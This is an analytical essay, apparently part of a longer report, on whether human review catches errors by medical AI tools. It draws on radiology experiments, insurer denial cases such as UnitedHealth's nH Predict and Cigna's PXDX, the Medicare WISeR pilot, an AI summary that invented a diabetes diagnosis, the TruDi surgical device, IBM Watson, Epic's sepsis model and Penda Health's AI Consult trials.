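A hospital that audited only these residents' image readings would have concluded that they were resisting the AI, but they deferred to it at the next step, when making the decision that affects the patient. Residents assign a category by fairly strict rules about what is visible, whereas the next step requires them to weigh risks, and a stated risk of cancer is hard to set aside when the alternative is to send the woman home.

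AI can also leave out something important, whereas the planted errors described so far were all things it wrote that should not have been there. Shin gave four language models 64 written radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated danger such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models reported the danger nearly every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of answers when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. The scenarios were short artificial texts, the paper is a single-author preprint, and other language models graded the answers. Still, a reviewer who checks the AI's report without going back to the image can miss such an omission, because a careful account of the nodule contains nothing to object to.

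### Members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied people who, unlike doctors, have no medical training to compare a chatbot's answer with. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK doctor-written descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

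The researchers also gave the same descriptions directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no measurably better than people who had only a search engine, even though the chatbot on its own gave the right answer in 95% of cases.

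The conversations showed that most of the correct advice was lost because participants could not draw it out or recognise it, a different problem from automation bias. Participants often left out important details, as people do when they don't know which symptoms matter, and the models sometimes misinterpreted incomplete messages. Relevant conditions came up in the conversations more often than in participants' final answers, because the chatbot had mentioned several possibilities and participants could not tell which to choose.

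Bean and colleagues' experiment provides evidence that the tests of ChatGPT Health could not. When they also ran it with simulated patients, played by a language model, in place of the human participants, the simulations did not predict how people would fare. This result is a reason for caution about any safety test that relies on simulated users, including some of the more careful ones.

The three models are now old. A newer one that asks good questions could recover some of the missing details, which should narrow the gap. Nobody can infer by how much from a model's own score, because the models in the experiment already scored 94.9% alone and still helped their users little. On the level of care, however, the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, so a better model could help even if people used it just as badly.

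### Would it be different with a real patient?

One objection to most of this research is that nothing was at stake. A radiologist who rates 50 mammograms for an experiment won't meet the women or face a lawsuit. She also can't telephone a colleague, look up last year's images or order another test. Sokol and colleagues complain that work on medical AI often lacks ecological validity, or resemblance to the conditions in which people actually make decisions.

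The objection is reasonable where it concerns information. Clinical history improved radiologists' assessments in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, and it might also alert a doctor that an AI is wrong. An experiment that withholds it measures how people perform without the information they need for contextual judgement. But Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results, and biased AI advice still lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11 percentage points.

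Higher stakes are less likely to help reviewers judge machine advice. The American radiologists who used CAD were reading real patients' mammograms and could be sued for mistakes, and the Copenhagen dispatchers were taking calls about people who were dying. Neither group measurably benefited from the software. These studies included no deliberately wrong advice, so they can't show how often wrong advice misled anyone, but they count against the idea that people sort good advice from bad when the stakes are high.

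Some features of experiments probably make people look better at catching machine errors than they are. Volunteers know they are being tested and have usually set the time aside. Errors are also common in experiments, whereas a good tool in everyday use may be right for weeks, which gives its users little practice in spotting errors and good reason to stop looking for them. In the mammography experiment, ten correct suggestions were enough to establish trust.

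None of these experiments tested a team. A tumour board may catch an error that one tired doctor accepts, or each member may assume that somebody else has checked. The experiments also rely heavily on images, where, according to Sokol and colleagues, doctors' error rates are about 1% to 2%, compared with around 15% in many other areas of medicine. Where doctors err more often on their own, advice can help more, but they are presumably less able to tell when it is wrong. Studies with real patients, such as the one in Penda Health's Kenyan clinics, are more informative on that point than written cases.

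### What has improved reliance

The best-supported remedies change when the advice arrives or which cases the person sees. There is much less evidence that urging people to be careful works. Dratsch suggested in comments published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that making users feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias, but his experiment did not test this. Bad advice still influenced the Pakistani doctors after 20 hours of training, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have helped.

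Making people think first seems to reduce overreliance on AI, at least outside medicine. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to adjust meals with the help of an imperfect AI. Some had to decide before they could see its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to request it. These participants accepted wrong suggestions less often than people who received the suggestion with an explanation straight away, but they still accepted some. They also liked these designs least, and staff in a busy emergency department would probably like them even less.

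Another approach is to divide cases between the AI and doctors, so that doctors don't have to decide when to trust it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists' mistakes in combining evidence can be corrected, it is usually best to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* examined a similar division of labour in reading chest X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The model was more accurate on the easier images and the doctors on the difficult ones. When the model assessed every image first and doctors reviewed those for which its prediction was uncertain, the results were better than those of either alone.

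This relies on the model's calibration instead of the doctors', because it works only if the AI's confidence is low where it is likely to be wrong. In this study the model's estimates of its own uncertainty were generally better than the doctors' estimates of theirs. But a model that has learned to diagnose pneumonia in everybody over 80 may do so with high confidence, and under this arrangement no doctor would see those patients' X-rays. A hospital that adopts it needs another way to find such errors, such as having doctors read a random sample of the confident cases without knowing what the AI concluded.

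Independent reading of that kind has long been used in breast screening. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) notes that two readers find more small cancers than one. A second reader may also help when both readers are machines. When Shin had a second model review 24 scenarios with an open-ended question about what was missing, it restored every finding the first model had left out. The test was small and did not measure how many false concerns the second model would raise in ordinary use.

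Sivaraman and colleagues propose dropping the AI's verdict altogether. They had 25 physicians think aloud while treating difficult sepsis cases with several kinds of AI information, such as unusual features of the patient or what other doctors had done in similar cases. The physicians used this information to resolve contradictions and consider alternatives, and found it most useful when it was new to them. The proposal resembles the redesign that followed INTERNIST-1, and the evidence for it has the same gap, because observing how doctors reason does not show whether they make better decisions.

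## Incident reports and lawsuits where a human was meant to check

The people in those experiments had the case in front of them and were free to disagree with the machine. A reviewer at an insurance company or clinic may lack both advantages. To correct an AI's mistake, she needs information that can reveal it, enough time to use that information, and the authority to overrule the software without being penalized. Lawsuits, leaked documents and incident reports give some idea of whether reviewers had all three. Much of this material is allegations and denials, and courts have resolved very little of it.

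### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Many older Americans receive their Medicare benefits from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. After a hospital stay, some need daily nursing or rehabilitation in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer decides how long it will pay. In 2023 the families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to wrongly deny this care. They allege that the tool overrode physicians' decisions, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

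UnitedHealth describes the tool very differently in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Its subsidiary naviHealth uses nH Predict to estimate, from the experience of similar patients, how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much function they will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and how likely they are to return to hospital. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with the facilities. They can approve a stay but not deny one. If they can't establish that a stay is medically necessary, they refer it to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors. UnitedHealth states that only these physicians deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's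 bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, also called the tool a guide to the care a patient may need.

If this account is accurate, the physicians have the patient's records and the authority to disagree with the software. Whether they have enough time depends on how many cases the coordinators send them.

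nH Predict could affect denials even if no physician saw its output. UnitedHealth says coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review a patient's stay, though they make the final choice of date. Suppose it estimates 14 days for a patient who really needs 18, and the coordinator schedules a review for day 14. The physician then has to make a close decision about someone nearly ready to leave, and may end her coverage four days early. If the coordinator had chosen day 18, the patient would have gone home and no physician would have considered a denial. This possibility follows from the company's description, but no court has found that it happened.

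The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The plaintiffs allege that these denials lacked proper justification. But UnitedHealth introduced new reviewers and new software at the same time, so the increase alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Denial rates for inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals might help separate the two, because the company says naviHealth does not use the tool for them. If denials rose just as steeply there, the reviewers or their instructions would be a more likely cause than the software. However, the court ruled that UnitedHealth does not have to produce documents about its policies at those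 facilities, because the plaintiffs had given no evidence that they were relevant.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. Those claims depend on whether the company honored its written statement to members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win without showing that nH Predict's estimates were inaccurate.

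The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works and how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw it. The company must also produce performance evaluations and records of pay and discipline, going back to November 2017, for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care. Those records could show whether employees were penalized for departing from the software's estimates, and so how much authority they had to overrule it. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the tool's source code, rules or data, which outside experts would need to test its accuracy.

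The plaintiffs also want compensation for what members overpaid for their insurance. By August 2026, the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence to that claim (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. It also set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

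### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Cigna's case offers more direct evidence of how long reviewers spent, because journalists saw the insurer's internal records. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total.

The software, called PXDX, is far simpler than nH Predict. It lists the illnesses for which Cigna accepts each test or procedure, and picks out claims whose diagnosis doesn't match. According to former employees, company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches without seeing the patients' records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. At five minutes each, they would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or roughly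 five years of full-time work.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the process lets doctors reject claims without examining them. It said PXDX speeds up payment for certain routine screenings and that, because the review happens after treatment, no patient loses care. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PXDX, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Ron Howrigon, another former executive, pointed out that Cigna had been paying all of them before.

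Muney defended the system on cost grounds. A conventional denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying for cheap tests had cost less than denying them. PXDX made denials cheap enough to be worthwhile. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Opening each file would have used up much or all of that saving. Automation bias therefore does not explain these denials, since a doctor who never opens the file forms no judgment of her own for the software to displace.

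Nick van Terheyden's medical record could have shown Cigna that his blood test was justified. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the $350 test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on the grounds that van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

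Van Terheyden is a physician, and few patients are as persistent as he was. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial. If 50 of 1,000 patients appeal and 40 win, the reversal rate is 80%, but anywhere from 4% to 99% of all 1,000 denials could have been wrong, because nobody has re-examined the other 950. A high reversal rate is good evidence that some denials were careless, but it can't be applied to people who never appealed, because they may have had weaker cases. A small number of appeals also doesn't mean that the denials were sound.

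Two Cigna members sued in federal court in California, alleging that the company broke the state's requirement of a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, according to The Hospitalist. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's output would have trouble complying with that state's law. The regulator was giving an opinion on the system as the reporter described it and had made no finding against Cigna.

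### Medicare's pilot in six states

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, had rarely required approval before treatment, known as prior authorisation. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began testing it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The six-year pilot, called WISeR, covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or misuse, including steroid injections in the spine and skin substitutes for wounds. There was a case for closer checks, since average Medicare spending per skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to figures from the health policy organisation KFF in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

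Each state has a private vendor that uses AI to compare a doctor's request with Medicare's existing coverage rules. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, software may approve a request on its own, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a reviewer. If Medicare denies a claim, the doctor or patient can appeal. CMS also audits the vendors' decisions and may drop a vendor that is often wrong.

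The reviewing clinicians work for vendors that earn money only by reducing spending. CMS pays each vendor up to 25% of the savings from its reviews, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. The newsletter, which campaigns against the pilot, reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". CMS replies that vendors bear the cost of resubmissions, earn nothing from refusals that patients overturn on appeal, and receive less if their accuracy is poor. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, found that low quality scores reduce a vendor's payments by only 5% to 10%. On those figures, a vendor entitled to $250 for avoiding a $1,000 procedure would still receive at least $225 with a low score.

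EFF reports from the same records that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix in Washington State, refused more than it approved, and CMS required it to submit a plan to correct its problems. Virtix has acknowledged procedural problems, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026). Unlike Cigna's 300,000 denials, these numbers do not by themselves suggest that the human review was a formality. At ten minutes each, 20,000 refusals would occupy six or seven clinicians working full time for three months, which a company could easily arrange.

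Figures from Texas could support either side. The vendor there approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review, compared with 92% nationally in Medicare Advantage, according to a Washington Post analysis that EFF cited in its lawsuit and AASM summarised. If the software approved the 62% alone, clinicians went on to approve 22 of the 38 in every 100 that it had held back, so they were plainly not rubber-stamping. But if a clinician had already reviewed those 38 before the vendor refused them, as CMS requires, more than half of the refusals were reversed on a second review. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS centre in charge of the pilot, said some difference from Medicare Advantage was to be expected at the outset.

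Tahir (2026) interviewed doctors and patients for the KFF Health News article *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, said he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, yet numbness was the reason given for the refusal. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal that referred to the middle of the back. The doctors suspected that the AI had garbled or invented information. Jeremy Friese, whose company Humata Health is the vendor in Oklahoma, said he had not heard of any such errors.

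It is unclear whether software wrote these refusals. Either way, if the doctors' accounts are accurate, human review failed in both cases, because a clinician who compared the refusal with the file should have noticed the contradiction.

Many of the complaints are about delays, which someone who reviews refusals can do little about. Bad management explains these delays better than misplaced trust in AI. CMS promised decisions within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF. PYMNTS reports that faulty web portals in Ohio and billing mismatches in Arizona caused some of the delays. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor in Ohio, warned CMS that it had not finished or fully tested its software, and said it would approve every request automatically until it had. CMS still launched on schedule, just over six months after announcing the pilot.

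The pilot reduced treatment. Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Steroid injections in the spine fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may never have reached a reviewer. Having a clinician review every refusal does not protect patients who give up or go elsewhere before asking. Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drove ten hours in total to get one injection, told KFF Health News that he might go to Kansas for the next.

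Senate Democrats tried to end the pilot in the summer of 2026, but Republicans blocked them, and CMS plans to add more services, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

### An invented diabetes diagnosis in London

In the summer of 2025, a healthy man in his twenties in London was invited to diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the entry in his medical record, and they read the notes together. Annie, a tool made by Anima Health that summarises documents for GP practices, had recorded type 2 diabetes, chest pain, probable heart disease and a list of drugs with doses. He had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, which the summary did not mention. It gave his hospital as "Health Hospital", at "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

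An NHS representative said the practice made "limited use of supervised AI" and called the incident "a one-off case of human error". A staff member responsible for checking such summaries had noticed the problems, but was then distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one.

This reviewer had already found and corrected the error, so neither automation bias nor a lack of information or authority explains the mistake. Training the reviewer to be more sceptical of AI would not have prevented it. A change to the software might have, such as preventing anyone from filing the original draft after it has been edited.

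"Human error" accurately describes the last step, but the worker did not invent the diagnosis. It is also unclear whether the incident was a one-off. It was discovered because a nurse happened to look at the record within a day, while she was with the patient, who knew he wasn't diabetic. A wrong dose in the notes of someone who did have diabetes would be much harder to spot. To find out how often such errors get through, the practice would have to compare a sample of filed summaries with the original hospital letters.

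### The TruDi navigation system

Surgeons have to check a machine's output during an operation, much faster than office staff do. The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021. The software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest safe route between two points the surgeon chooses.

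In a 2026 investigation, Reuters counted the reports about the device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received. In the device's roughly three years on the market before the change, the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. It received at least 100 afterwards. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that the system misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. One describes a punctured skull base, and two describe strokes after damage to a major artery.

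Both stroke patients have sued, and one alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before the company added AI. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and the system or its AI.

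Integra is right about the limits of the reports. If the 100 reports accumulated over about four years, the annual number rose from fewer than three to about 25, roughly nine times as many. But the reports don't give the number of operations, and if surgeons used the device nine times as often, the risk in each operation might not have changed. People may also file more reports about a product that has attracted lawsuits, and the new version may differ from the old one in more than its AI. On the other hand, some accidents go unreported, so the true number could be higher than 100. An increase this large deserves an investigation that counts operations with each version of the software and compares the positions it displayed with the real ones.

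The surgeon is supposed to catch the device's errors and has the authority to ignore its display, but he may lack the information that would give him reason to. In one of the two lawsuits, the patient's lawyer told the judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Reuters could not check those records, which are under a court's protective order. If the claim is true, the surgeon was relying on the device for his location, which he would have needed to know independently to recognize that the device was wrong. Acclarent also paid the surgeon, who performed both operations, more than $550,000 in consulting fees between 2014 and 2024. This doesn't prove that he trusted the device too much, but it makes him a less independent check on it.

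Recalls are better documented than accident reports. According to Reuters, researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. A recall can be for a minor fault that harmed nobody, and 60 devices is a small share of the 1,357 or more that the FDA has authorised. But more testing could often have caught the faults that appear within months of release. Doctors can't be expected to catch all such faults, especially silent ones. In reports sent to the FDA, for example, a heart monitor was alleged to have missed abnormal heartbeats.

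### Is a clinician in the loop a safeguard?

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argue that this policy moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on it as a failsafe. In their example, a specialist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a lump that she judges to be a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she agrees with the AI, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she disagrees, she has to document and justify her decision not to do a biopsy and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for the delay in treatment if the AI is right.

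Suppose that two of every 100 such lumps are cancerous, and the specialist knows this. If she overrules the AI every time, she will be right 98 times, but two patients will have a delayed diagnosis and a record showing that she dismissed a warning. If she always accepts its advice, 98 people will have unnecessary procedures, but hardly anybody will blame her for them. She may choose the biopsies even though she knows exactly how often the AI is wrong, so human calibration is not the main difficulty in this example. Changing who is liable might change her choice, but more training in when to trust the AI would not.

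In June 2026 the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against negligence claims, made a similar complaint about British law. It argued that AI software may not count as a "product" under the rules that make manufacturers strictly liable for defects, so injured patients have to sue the clinician or the NHS. Whether a clinician is meant to check the output can also determine whether software is regulated as a medical device. Under July 2026 guidance from the British regulator, the MHRA, medical device rules don't cover a tool that only drafts notes or summaries for a clinician to check, but they do cover one that acts without a clinician's review.

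Even so, a check can be worth having without being a failsafe. The nurse in London found an error that both the software and the first reviewer had let through. Suppose an AI makes serious mistakes in 200 of 10,000 summaries. If reviewers catch 80% of them, 40 remain instead of 200. Toro-Tobon and colleagues' objection becomes stronger if the developer releases worse software because reviewers will check it. If that software makes serious mistakes in 1,000 summaries and reviewers still catch 80%, 200 remain, as many as the better software would have produced with no review. Human review therefore improves safety only if developers and regulators demand as much of the software as they would without it.

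Afzal, a commentator on the Medicare pilot quoted by Medical Device Network, thinks a named reviewer should sign off on every denial. A name makes it easier to hold somebody responsible, but the medical director who denied 121,000 claims in two months had signed Cigna's letter to van Terheyden. A signature is better evidence of review if the insurer also records how long the reviewer had the file open and how often she overruled the software. These records would not prove that she overruled it in the right cases. To measure that, the insurer could slip requests with known errors into the queue and count how many of the errors its reviewers catch.

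## What developers and hospitals say they learned, and what they changed

People who built or bought a disappointing tool usually know more about it than outsiders, but they have products and reputations to protect. Their accounts are more convincing if they changed something as a result, and more convincing still if someone tested the change.

### IBM's insiders on Watson

After Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, David Ferrucci, the scientist behind it, warned IBM's business staff to be careful what they promised. His team had built Watson to identify word patterns and predict answers to quiz questions, and he thought it might fail a second-grade reading test. His colleagues listened politely, but "It wasn't the marketing message," he says in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former IBM managers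 and scientists. He left IBM the year after he gave the warning.

Martin Kohn, formerly chief medical scientist at IBM Research, remembers proposing a smaller first project, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. "I was told I didn't understand," he said. The results of such a project could have been checked sooner, because a hospital can often find out within weeks whether a patient reacted to a drug but may wait years to learn whether cancer advice was right. Other insiders blamed top managers, most of whom came from sales and services and may not have understood how specialised Watson was. Manoj Saxena, who once ran the Watson business, said the work was far harder and slower than IBM had expected.

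Ferrucci and Kohn were recalling these events a decade later, when the outcome was known, and their accounts reflect well on both of them. But Ferrucci's warning fits what happened at MD Anderson, where Watson had trouble interpreting doctors' notes.

The lesson that IBM should have started small is harder to confirm. At the University of North Carolina, the oncologists had seen Watson on the quiz show and assumed it was an answer machine, while IBM's engineers were frustrated by gaps in the genetic data. "We talked past each other for about a year," said Norman Sharpless, who headed the cancer centre. They eventually found a narrower job that suited the software, searching thousands of research papers for the mutations in a patient's tumour and suggesting treatments the doctors might have missed. It sometimes worked, but IBM still couldn't turn it into a successful product. The company discontinued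 Watson for Genomics at the end of 2020 and also shelved Watson for Oncology.

IBM then turned Watson into a set of business tools for tasks such as accounting and customer service. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence compared Watson with rival services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google on standard language tasks, such as picking out the names of people and places, and found it as good or sometimes better. Lohr presents this as a sign of recovery, which is true of the software, but the comparison is not evidence about medicine because IBM had largely stopped trying to advise on treatment.

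These insiders blame ambition, timing, marketing and messy data, and none of them blames doctors for trusting Watson too much. Two people closer to the cancer product had also criticised how it was built. In leaked slides, Andrew Norden criticised the thin training data and the use of doctors' preferences in place of guidelines, and Mark Kris described how slowly his team in New York could update it. Bad timing is the easiest of these explanations for IBM to accept, because it implies that the idea was sound. "Innovation is always a process," said Rob Thomas, the executive then in charge of Watson. Norden's criticism is harder to accept, since IBM could have fixed those faults with the technology it had.

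### Epic lets hospitals train its sepsis model

Epic disputed the Michigan findings in 2021, but the second version of its sepsis model, released in 2022, addressed several of the criticisms. Hospitals can train the new version on their own patients' data. Epic also changed its definition of sepsis and gave hospitals tools for testing the model locally.

Local training should help where patients are unusual. A model trained at a cancer centre, for instance, can learn that an abnormal blood count is routine there. But a small hospital with 5,000 stays a year and sepsis in 2% of them has only about 100 new cases a year to train on. The model also learns local habits. If a hospital's doctors tend to overlook sepsis in elderly patients, its records will understate how often those patients have it, and a model trained on those records may miss it too.

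The new version outperformed the original in the tests described earlier, but Epic also changed the type of model, so the tests don't show how much of the improvement came from local training. The version tested around Boston had a similar AUC without local training, although the patients and methods differed. To isolate the effect of local training, a hospital would have to run the new model with and without it on the same patients.

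### How AI Consult works in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, which see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship but no medical degree. In 2019 Penda began adding automatic reminders to its record software for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to more than 90%, although Penda was making other improvements at the same time. The reminders could not cover every illness that clinical officers see, so in February 2024 Penda added a button that sent the patient's notes to a language model for comment. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

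*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that replaced the button in January 2025. AI Consult runs in the background. Whenever the clinician fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves to another, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a summary of local guidelines and some examples. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means the model found no concern. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must read and acknowledge before continuing, though she still makes the final decision, as she does with every colour.

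Much of the development went into deciding when the tool should interrupt the clinician. Penda first tried checking the record only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. In another early version, acknowledging a red alert set off a new check of a half-written note, which could produce another red alert. The team also had to decide which problems should trigger a red alert. They included missing vital signs because it is hard to choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. They often left out gaps in the patient's history because filling every gap would have changed the clinicians' work too much, and clinicians might have begun to ignore the alerts.

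### The first study of AI Consult

The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Only some of the clinicians had the tool. Independent doctors then looked for errors in the notes.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
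| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that roughly 35% of visits without the tool involved an error in diagnosis and 55% an error in treatment, compared with about 29% and 48% with it. That would be a substantial improvement in care if the notes record it accurately. But if a clinician asks about a symptom and doesn't write down the answer, the notes look the same as if she had never asked. AI Consult prompts clinicians to complete their notes, and the largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, where fuller notes would make the most difference. Ratings by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, showed larger reductions than the doctors' ratings did.

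The share of visits in which the tool's first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the software flagged them. Clinicians may also have been learning to write notes in a way that triggered fewer alerts. Red alerts were meant to interrupt clinicians only when the risk was serious, but they remained common.

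The study found no clear benefit to patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. No one reported harm caused by the tool's advice.

OpenAI concludes that medicine has a "model-implementation gap", meaning that models are already capable but clinics have not worked out how to use them. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells models, and seven of the study's 18 authors worked for it and ten for Penda. OpenAI's evidence is that the tool had more effect after an initial period, once Penda began actively helping staff to understand it and encouraging them to use it. But during that initial period Penda was also correcting the software and clinicians were getting used to it, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching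 from the effects of better software and practice.

### The randomised trial

A mostly different group of researchers tested almost the same tool in a randomised trial at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial and the health charity PATH sponsored it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The researchers included Penda staff but nobody from OpenAI, and they randomised 103 clinical officers rather than individual patients.

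*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, as its main outcome. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

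The raw figures can favour one group and the adjusted figures the other when the groups are spread differently across clinics, as they were here. One clinic contributed 585 patients to the control group and 90 to the AI group, while another contributed 24 and 329. Suppose the tool cuts failures by a quarter everywhere, from 4% to 3% at a clinic with sicker patients and from 1% to 0.75% at a healthier one. If 600 of 1,000 AI patients attend the first clinic but only 300 of 1,000 control patients do, the AI group will still have more failures, 21 compared with 19. Adjustment removes this distortion, but the adjusted result in the real trial is still compatible with no effect.

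Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per 1,000 patients. The reduction could not have been much larger, because treatment failed for only about 2% of patients at these clinics. The first study implied diagnostic errors in about a third of visits there without the tool, so most of those errors can hardly have led to a failure within two weeks. One reason is that many infections clear up whatever the clinician does.

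The trial confirmed that the notes improved. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. But the tool did not measurably change correct antibiotic use or the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition, and clinicians with the tool identified slightly fewer people at risk of diabetes. Antibiotic costs fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model.

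Some benefits would not show up in these averages. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A referral like that could change a child's life without affecting the number of treatment failures in a fortnight. Detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

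### What clinicians did with red alerts

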